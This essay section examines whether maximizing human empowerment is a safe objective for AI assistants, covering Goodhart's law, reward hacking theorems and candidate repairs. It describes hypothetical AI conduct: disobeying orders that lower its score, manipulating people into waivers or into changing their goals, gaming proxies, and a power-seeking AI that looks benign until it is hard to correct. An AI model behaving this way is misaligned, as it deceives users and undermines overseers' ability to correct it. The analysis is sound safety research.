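Two plans can be the same at almost every step and still have very different results. Suppose someone saves for 30 years and spends everything on a trip in the 31st. An assistant that maximized their wealth would also save for those 30 years but never pay for the trip, so the two plans would match in 30 of 31 years. If the person saved for 300 years instead, the plans would match in 300 of 301, but the assistant would still never pay for the trip.

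One reader of Cannell's essay feared that an AI that maximized empowerment would turn people with very different goals into people who only wanted power. Cannell answered that the paths to power differ from person to person, and that an AI that truly sought to empower someone would also give them power over itself. The saver could then order the AI to book the trip. But this helps only if the AI obeys orders that lower its score, and an AI that only maximizes its score has a reason to disobey them.

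### What the theorem guarantees

Cannell relies on earlier work for the claim that plans converge. Myers and colleagues prove a more specific result, which links effective empowerment to the reward a person gets:

J ≥ (e/β) × √E

This is the inequality from the beginning, rearranged to give a minimum for J, the person's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. E is their effective empowerment, measured here in nats, and β is their consistency. The theorem assumes that goals are evenly spread, that all states are within reach and that the horizon is long.

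The proof starts from the fact that a person's goal shapes both what they do now and where they end up. With a long enough horizon, their actions carry information about the future only by revealing the goal. Actions can reveal the goal only if the person favours some over others, which they do because those actions bring more reward. A high score therefore means the person gains something from being able to choose.

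For a person with β = 5.4, a score of 0.25 nats guarantees an average reward of at least 0.25, and a score of 1 nat guarantees at least 0.5. But the theorem guarantees only a minimum, so it allows the average reward to fall from 0.9 to 0.6 while the score rises from 0.25 to 1, which is the kind of loss Goodhart's law is about.

An evenly weighted average over possible goals can also rise while some people lose any chance of reaching theirs. Suppose a person might have any of 100 goals and reaches each with probability 0.5. An assistant raises the probability to 0.7 for 90 of the goals and makes the other ten impossible. The evenly weighted average rises from 0.5 to 0.63. But if more than about 29 percent of people hold one of the ten impossible goals, the average probability among actual people falls. Goal-attainment power would still rise, from 4.6 to 5.5 bits.

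Myers and colleagues note that their argument can work for other distributions of goals if it includes a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. To calculate the correction, a designer would have to know what people in general want. The assistant still wouldn't need to guess any one person's goal, but the designer could be wrong about what the population wants.

The proof requires more than the stated assumption about reachable states. Someone facing two one-way doors satisfies the assumption as worded, because they could still end up in either room. But the proof also requires that where the person is now and what they do next make no difference in the long run, and their choice of door does make a difference. A game that keeps restarting from random positions meets this stricter condition. The guarantee doesn't cover people facing irreversible choices, such as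 a couple deciding whether to have a child.

### How a proxy fails without a wrong guess

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy can fail. All four can affect an empowerment score, even if the assistant makes no mistake about what anyone wants.

In the regressional variant, choosing the highest score also selects for error. Suppose an assistant compares plans that would all give a person 5 bits of empowerment, and its estimates have a standard deviation of 1 bit. On average, the best-looking of ten plans will seem to be worth 6.5 bits, and the best-looking of 1,000 will seem to be worth 8.2. If one of the 1,000 really were worth 7 bits, an overrated plan would usually score higher.

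In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, a proxy works in ordinary conditions but fails when pushed to extremes. For example, the empowerment bonus in Lunar Lander helped at a low weight but caused hovering at a high one.

In the causal variant, the proxy and the goal are usually correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal. For example, the assistant in the driverless car could raise the passenger's measured influence by looking away from the traffic light.

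In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, other people exploit the proxy. For example, someone might hide their savings to get more help from an assistant that favours the least powerful.

### What the score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies proxies that cover only some of the things a person cares about. Such proxies are most dangerous when those things compete for the same resources. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), strong optimization causes arbitrarily large losses in what the proxy omits, in exchange for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy.

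Suppose someone has 100 coins to divide between tools, which give them more options, and comfort, which doesn't. Each doubling of either is worth 1 point to them, and the assistant's score counts only the tools:

| Coins for tools | Coins for comfort | Assistant's score | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 5.64 | 11.3 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.49 | 9.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 6.63 | 6.6 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 6.64 | 3.3 |

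The last step adds about 0.01 to the score and takes 3.3 points from the person. Some comforts also keep people healthy and active, so a good measure of empowerment would count part of the value of those comforts. It would omit the rest by design, not because of a wrong guess about anyone's goal.

If we treat the score as the person's real benefit plus an error, the harm from strong optimization also depends on how extreme the errors can be. If large errors are rarer than large benefits, the option with the highest score will usually be a good one. If large errors are more common, the highest score will mostly reflect error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that designers of general-purpose AI can't know in advance how common large errors are, and that the harmful case is a plausible default. Channel capacity raises a specific concern because adding digits to the keypad is a much easier way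 to increase the score than giving someone more careers to choose from.

### Could any single score be safe for everyone?

Under Joar Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition, as summarized in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), hacking occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy lowers the expected true reward. They proved that if an AI can choose among all possible ways of behaving, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks those behaviors exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward treats them all as equally good.

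Their proof covers ordinary reward functions, not empowerment scores, which also depend on how a person's behaviour relates to what happens later. But a similar problem arises for any score that is the same for everyone. If the score ranks keeping a house above selling it, raising the score harms anyone who wants to sell, and the opposite ranking harms anyone who wants to stay. Ranking the two equally would avoid both harms, but it wouldn't help an assistant choose between them. The conflict disappears when help only adds options, such as unlocking one door without closing another.

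Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a highly capable AI can safely maximize it. They find that

bits needed ≥ D / p

where D depends on how hard it is to identify a safe outcome, and p is the best chance a capable AI has, averaged over the environments it might face, of bringing about any particular outcome. Since most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, the objective has to identify many safe ones. If safety requires an average value of 0.5 and maximizing an arbitrary objective would give about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, the objective would need at least 4 million bits of information about what people prefer.

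The theorem doesn't apply directly to empowerment, although by its standard an objective that contains nothing about a person's goals looks hopeless. It assumes that the objective was chosen using no information about the AI's environment beyond what people's preferences reveal. An empowerment score depends on the environment, because people can do different things in different environments. The basic version of the theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. It is unclear whether information about the environment could make up for missing information about preferences.

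Marklund and colleagues also show that the danger comes from competence. An AI that acts at random is useless but mostly harmless, and a moderately capable one can do some good even if its objective contains little information. They add that designers can usually fix a failure once they find it, but there are too many possible failures to exclude them all in advance. For instance, a designer who removed the keypad from the score would still have to find the cosmetic switches.

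### Does empowerment survive strong optimization?

In another discussion on LessWrong, one participant doubted that the concept of empowerment would survive heavy optimization pressure. Cannell replied that it was about as immune to Goodhart's law as an objective could be. An AI that maximized a crude measure of happiness might fill the universe with smiling faces, and one that maximized a company's share price might cause hyperinflation. But an AI that maximized human empowerment, he argued, would keep people alive and able to pursue whatever they wanted.

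Cannell also argued that empowerment is by definition the best proxy for an unknown goal. In this argument, Goodhart's law describes how far the best plans for a proxy diverge from the best plans for the real goal as optimization increases, and empowerment is the objective whose best plans are closest to those of all reasonable goals.

But the best available proxy can still be far from what a particular person wants. A designer also has to give the AI a specific formula to maximize, such as channel capacity, and defining the target as "whatever plans converge on" doesn't show that any formula matches it. Cannell accepted that practical approximations might be vulnerable to Goodhart's law, depending on the details.

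A reader of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* described a failure that doesn't depend on approximation. An AI could force a person to sit in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous influence but no idea how to use it.

Suppose a console has 1,024 buttons, each leading to a different future. If someone scrambles the labels, the channel capacity stays at 10 bits, although the person using the console now gets the future they intended only about once in 1,024 attempts. The reader added that people may not want all the power they could have. For example, they might want to make sure that a typing error can't destroy the sun. If the user asked the AI to disconnect 24 catastrophic buttons from a clearly labelled console, its capacity would fall to 9.97 bits. An AI that maximized channel capacity would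 therefore prefer the scrambled console with 1,024 buttons to the clearly labelled one with 1,000.

Heitzig and Potham's measure of goal-attainment power would favour the labelled console, as long as the AI's model of the person is right. If the AI wrongly predicted that the person could break the code, it would not penalise the box.

### Are the remaining mistakes easier to find?

Leaving out the person's goal moves the risk of error to other choices. This table compares them with a wrong guess about the goal:

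| What is wrong | Example | What could reveal it | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's goal | The assistant opens door B for someone who wants C | The person objects or walks to C | The person waits and gives no new evidence |
| The variables | The score counts stored numbers as much as careers | Someone checks the list of variables | A network has learned the variables, so there is no list to read |
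| The horizon | The assistant never lets a saver spend | The saver asks for the money | The plan looks sensible for 30 years |
| The human model | The menu is too short | The person asks for something that isn't on it | The person never learns what is missing |
| The people counted | The assistant leaves out a newborn baby | Someone compares its list with the people it affects | Leaving the baby out raises the score |

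None of the experiments described so far compared how easily people notice these different mistakes. Errors in a goal-agnostic objective may be easier to find, because the designer makes a limited number of choices, often the same ones for every user, and an auditor could examine many of them before anyone uses the assistant. By contrast, a guess about a goal may be wrong for one user and right for the next, so nobody can check it in advance.

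On the other hand, if an assistant guesses a person's goal wrong, the person can correct it by saying what they want. A goal-agnostic assistant doesn't use that information. If its horizon is too short or its variables leave out something important, the designer has to change the objective, and until then the same mistake may affect every user.

Convergence makes some mistakes harder to find. Cannell acknowledges that an AI seeking power for people and one seeking power for itself would look very similar at first, because both would begin by gathering resources and knowledge. He expects their words and actions to reveal little about the difference, but hopes that tests in simulated worlds and tools for examining an AI's internal workings would tell them apart. An AI with the wrong time horizon or an incomplete list of people could also make the same early plans as one without those faults,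 and might have become hard to correct by the time their plans diverged.

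## Can added goals, limits or caution repair the objective?

Designers who can't find every fault in an empowerment score could add a goal to it, learn which goals matter, use the score only as a limit, follow it less strictly, or let people overrule the result. Researchers have tested few of these repairs, and several need the information about goals that empowerment was meant to make unnecessary.

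### Adding a task reward

Du and colleagues' formula already adds the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight c, to a general reward. If that reward includes the person's goal, the assistant has a reason to let the person use up options to reach it. But c must be large enough to make helping worth the assistant's effort, and small enough that the assistant doesn't get in the person's way.

Suppose a robot can move a crate to give a person 1 more bit of empowerment for ten steps, but the battery power this uses lowers its general reward by 0.1. The robot moves the crate only if c, the weight on empowerment, exceeds 1/100. Later, the same person wants to leave a hall with eight rooms, where they have 3 bits, and shut themselves in one of the rooms for 100 steps. Reaching the room adds 1 to the general reward but loses 3 bits per step, or 300 in total, so the robot blocks the person if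 c exceeds 1/300. No single weight works for both tasks, and any weight between 1/300 and 1/100 fails at both.

A designer could set a different weight for each task, as Du and colleagues did for the lander by trying a range of values. A general-purpose assistant would then have to recognise which task the person is doing, which is a form of goal inference.

### Switching when the assistant is unsure

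Du and colleagues suggested hybrid methods because their goal-inference assistants got stuck, and raising human empowerment would have freed them. One hybrid would use goal inference while it is confident about the person's goal and raise empowerment otherwise.

The switch needs a measure of confidence. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) uses the gap between the probabilities of the most likely goal and the second most likely. If those are 60 and 30 percent, the confidence is 0.3.

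Such a switch helps when the assistant is uncertain, but not when it is confident about the wrong goal. Suppose the assistant's list of possible goals contains rooms B and D, but the person wants C, which is not on the list and lies beyond B. The assistant assumes that people step towards their goal 80 percent of the time, so each step towards B multiplies the odds of B over D by four. After three steps the odds are 64 to 1 and the assistant's confidence is 0.97. It keeps inferring goals and may push a block onto C. If the person then stops and waits, waiting favours neither B nor D, so the confidence stays at 0.97 and the assistant never switches.

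Adding "something else" to the list would help. Suppose it starts with a probability of 10 percent, and B and D split the rest. Suppose also that someone with an unlisted goal steps in either direction equally often, but is ten times as likely to stop and wait as someone pursuing B or D. After the three steps, B is still 18 times as likely as "something else". After two steps of waiting, "something else" is about 5 times as likely as B, and the assistant can switch to empowerment. But this fix adds a model of how people behave when they are stuck, and that model can be wrong too.

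In *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026), filtering the goal estimate over time made it more stable, but also made the stated confidence less accurate and could delay the response when people changed their minds. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) replaces a fixed rule with a learned one that sets the level of assistance based on the probabilities of the different goals. Neither method uses empowerment as a fallback.

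The coding assistant of Ellis and colleagues comes closer, because it writes while the next words are predictable, then returns control to the programmer. Other researchers have tested a similar handover on judgment tasks, with a person deciding the cases an AI is unsure about. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), this gave more accurate ratings than either people or the AI alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the best version reached 69.3 percent accuracy, only 0.4 percentage points above the AI alone. The AI's confidence didn't track its accuracy closely enough to identify the cases where people would have done better.

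A switch between goal inference and empowerment would have the same problem, since it helps only if the system has low confidence when its guesses about the goal are wrong. No one seems to have published a test yet of the switch that Du and colleagues had in mind.

### Learning which goals matter

Heitzig and Potham suggest a gradual version. Their goal-attainment power gives every possible goal the same weight, and a designer could replace the equal weights with probabilities that the assistant updates as it watches the person:

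I(s) = log₂ Σ p(g) × C(s, g)^ζ

Here p(g) is the probability that the person has goal g, and C is again the chance of reaching it. If all the probabilities are equal, the formula ranks situations as before. If one goal has probability 1, the assistant helps only with that goal. Heitzig and Potham point out that a designer can choose any position between these extremes by setting how fast the assistant learns and unlearns.

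Learned weights would remove some earlier absurdities, since an assistant would soon stop counting numbers on a keypad that nobody uses. But they would also make the assistant willing to sacrifice goals it considers unlikely. Suppose a person can reach each of eight rooms 70 percent of the time, and the assistant could make room 1 certain by closing off the other seven. With ζ = 2, leaving the rooms open gives a sum of 0.7² = 0.49, and closing off the seven gives p, the probability that the person wants room 1. The assistant therefore closes them once p exceeds 49 percent, but this improves the person's chance of getting what they want only if p exceeds 70 percent. Between those values, the preference for reliability, which was meant to protect people, makes the assistant close off rooms when the person would be better served by leaving them open.

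The weights come from behaviour, so the gambler's problem returns. If an assistant starts out undecided and assumes people do what they want nine times in ten, seeing someone visit the casino on seven evenings out of ten would lead it to conclude, at odds of 6,561 to 1, that they want to gamble. It would conclude this even if they want to stop and keep failing. Unlearning limits the damage. If the assistant discards half of its accumulated evidence (measured as the logarithm of the odds) every evening, the odds can never exceed 81 to 1, but it would forget a firm resolution just as quickly.

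Learned weights can also give the assistant an incentive to change what the person wants. Suppose there are two goals, a harder one that the person reaches half the time and an easier one that they always reach. If the assistant gives the harder goal a probability of 90 percent, the score is log₂ (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1) = −1.6 bits. Persuading the person to want the easier goal, so that the probabilities swap, raises the score to −0.1 bits. Under equal weights, the same persuasion would gain nothing. A designer could prevent this by making the assistant judge every plan by today's weights, but then it would keep serving goals that the person no longer has.

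An assistant that pursues the user's actual goal can still disempower other people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, such an assistant disempowered the bystander in nearly every layout when it could freeze them. Inferring the user's goal more accurately wouldn't give it a reason to stop, because its reward doesn't depend on the bystander's empowerment.

### Setting a floor under people's power

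Instead of maximizing power, an assistant could pursue some other objective and merely keep people's power from falling too far. Heitzig and Potham describe a rule of this kind, in which a robot helps its current user, inferring what they want, but may take only permissible actions. For one person, with the rule's parameters set to 1, an action is permissible if

expected value of Σₜ γᵗ 2^(−Iₜ) after the action ≤ 2^(−I) / (1 − γ)

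The left side adds up the penalties for low power from the next step onwards. The right side is that total if the person's power stayed at its present level, I, forever.

Sometimes no action satisfies the rule, a danger that Heitzig and Potham mention for constraints in general. For a person with 10 bits and a discount factor of 0.99, the right side is about 0.1. If an illness is about to reduce them to 9 bits whatever the robot does, the left side is about 0.2 for every action, including doing nothing, so none satisfies the rule. The designer then has to choose a fallback. If the robot takes the action that comes closest to the floor, it is maximizing empowerment again and considers what the user wants only to break ties. Floors for several people can also conflict, for instance when ten colleagues each need a meeting room and there are only eight rooms.

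A designer could instead require that people end up with no less power than if the robot had done nothing. The robot would then always be allowed to do nothing. But it couldn't help someone in a wheelchair who wants to go into a room and close the door, because they would have more options if it left them in the hall.

A high enough floor on empowerment stops the robot from helping people who reach a goal by giving up power. The couple who want a child would go from 5.3 bits to 3, so a floor at their present level would prevent the robot from helping them, while a fixed floor of 3 bits would allow it. Any floor above zero would prevent it from helping a patient go home to die. But a floor of 3 bits gives other people little protection, because the robot could still cut someone's possible outcomes from 1,024 to eight for the slightest gain in its main objective.

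A floor on empowerment also has the faults of the measure it uses. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two interfaces for a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The first has a channel capacity of 9 bits, but it blocks all four goals and offers only seven switches that affect nothing the person wants. The second puts every goal within reach and has a capacity of 3.7 bits. A floor of 5 bits would allow the useless interface and rule out the useful one. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes the general point that measuring a loss in channel capacity doesn't show what people can still attain by their own standards.

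A floor on goal-attainment power would allow the useful interface if the four goals are on the list. It could also limit dependence on the AI if the designer measured people's power with the AI switched off. A floor of 4 bits would rule out the assistant that leaves people with 2 bits when it fails and allow the one that leaves them with 6.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a statistic that a company could calculate from its records to check whether people are keeping their power. It compares how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often they would achieve it by chance. These two rates determine the minimum amount of information that a session reveals about the person's goal. With eight goals and a chance rate of one in eight, that minimum is 2.25 bits if people succeed 90 percent of the time and 0.60 bits if they succeed 50 percent of the time.

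But a success rate of zero still guarantees 0.19 bits, because a system that always thwarts people also reveals something about what they wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore describe the statistic as a measurement, not a training signal. Calculating it also requires knowing what each person was trying to do.

### Following the score less strictly

Soft maximization needs no information about goals. The assistant chooses between two actions with odds of

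2^(β × difference in score)

where β is the strength of maximization. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches full maximization.

How well a low strength protects against actions that only seem empowering depends on the size of the error. Suppose one action gives a person 3 real bits, while another adds the eight-digit keypad, for 26.6 spurious bits. The table compares this case with a small error, in which the assistant overrates a slightly worse action at 3.5 bits, and with an error-free choice between 3 bits and none.

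| Strength β | Keypad over the 3-bit action | Overrated action over the 3-bit action | 3-bit action over a useless one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | more than 10³⁵ to 1 | 5.7 to 1 | 32,768 to 1 |
| 1 | 13 million to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.003 to 1 | 1.02 to 1 |

At a strength of 1, the assistant usually picks the useful action over the useless one, and the small error barely affects it, but it still chooses the keypad practically every time. At a strength of 0.1, it still favours the keypad by five to one, and it hardly distinguishes between helping and doing nothing useful. No positive strength makes it favour the 3-bit action over the keypad, because this kind of caution weakens every preference but leaves their order unchanged.

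Caution works better when bad actions are rare. If the keypad is available alongside 999 useful actions worth 3 bits each, an assistant with a strength of 0.1 picks the keypad only 0.5 percent of the time, while one with a strength of 1 almost always picks it. But the assistant also seldom picks good actions when they are rare. If a single 3-bit action is available alongside 999 useless ones, the assistant picks it 0.8 percent of the time at a strength of 1 and 0.1 percent at 0.1.

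Heitzig and Potham tested soft maximization in a small grid world, raising the strength from 1 to 5 during training. A locked door separated a simulated person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned, without knowing the goal, to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. So a softly maximizing robot can still be useful. But the grid contained nothing like the keypad, and at a strength of 5 the robot would have had almost no protection against it.

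### Asking, explaining and accepting a veto

An assistant could also ask people whether they want to waive the floor for a particular decision. Their consent would settle cases where the formulas fail, such as the climber, the couple and the patient. The assistant would then be using evidence about what one person wants, and it would need a rule for people who change their minds, like the gambler at the casino door. Consent covers only the person who gives it, so a manager can't waive the floor for colleagues who have nowhere to meet. And if a waiver lets the assistant score higher on its main objective, the assistant has a reason to talk people into granting one.

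Asking people questions also takes up their time. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that doesn't depend on clarifying questions, because questions interrupt programmers and can feel burdensome.

Consent means little unless people understand the proposal, and explanations don't always help them understand it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, some forms of assistance that showed people the AI's reasoning and ratings made them significantly less accurate than they were without assistance.

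A veto similarly depends on people noticing what is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* includes a test on questions where the AI had low confidence. AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and no veto was needed. Where the AI was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Those questions had correct answers, and many failures of an empowerment-based assistant would be easier to spot. A pilot can see that the lander is hovering, and a person in the hall knows that the door is locked. A veto would work well in these cases as long as the assistant obeys it. But few users would think to veto 40 harmless-looking switches in an app, or a menu that omits something they have never heard of.

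The table lists the repairs that seem most likely to help with each failure. It includes three narrower proposals: a penalty on false beliefs, a built-in assumption that the assistant may fail, and joint empowerment, which adds the bystander's score to the user's.

| Failure | Most promising repair | Information it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks goals that use up options | Task reward, switching or learned weights | The person's goal and its value | A wrong guess blocks a different goal |
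| Undoes commitments | Consent given in advance | Which of the person's conflicting wishes counts | The person changes their mind |
| Overprotects people | A floor that people can waive | Informed consent | The assistant seeks waivers for its own ends |
| Misjudges what people can do | Soft maximization, if the error is small | A suitable strength | Large errors still dominate |
| Inflates its score | Learned weights on goals | What people want | Unusual goals lose protection |
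| Changes people | Penalty on false beliefs | What people believe | The assistant can still change habits and desires |
| Makes people dependent | Assumed failure, or a floor on unaided power | How likely failure is, or what people can do alone | A wrong estimate permits dependence or prevents useful help |
| Harms bystanders | Joint empowerment, or a floor for each person | Who is affected and what they can do | The user gets less help, or the floors conflict |
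| Supplies dangerous tools | Checks on users, with a veto for someone else | Who is asking and why | Checks turn away harmless people and miss some misusers |
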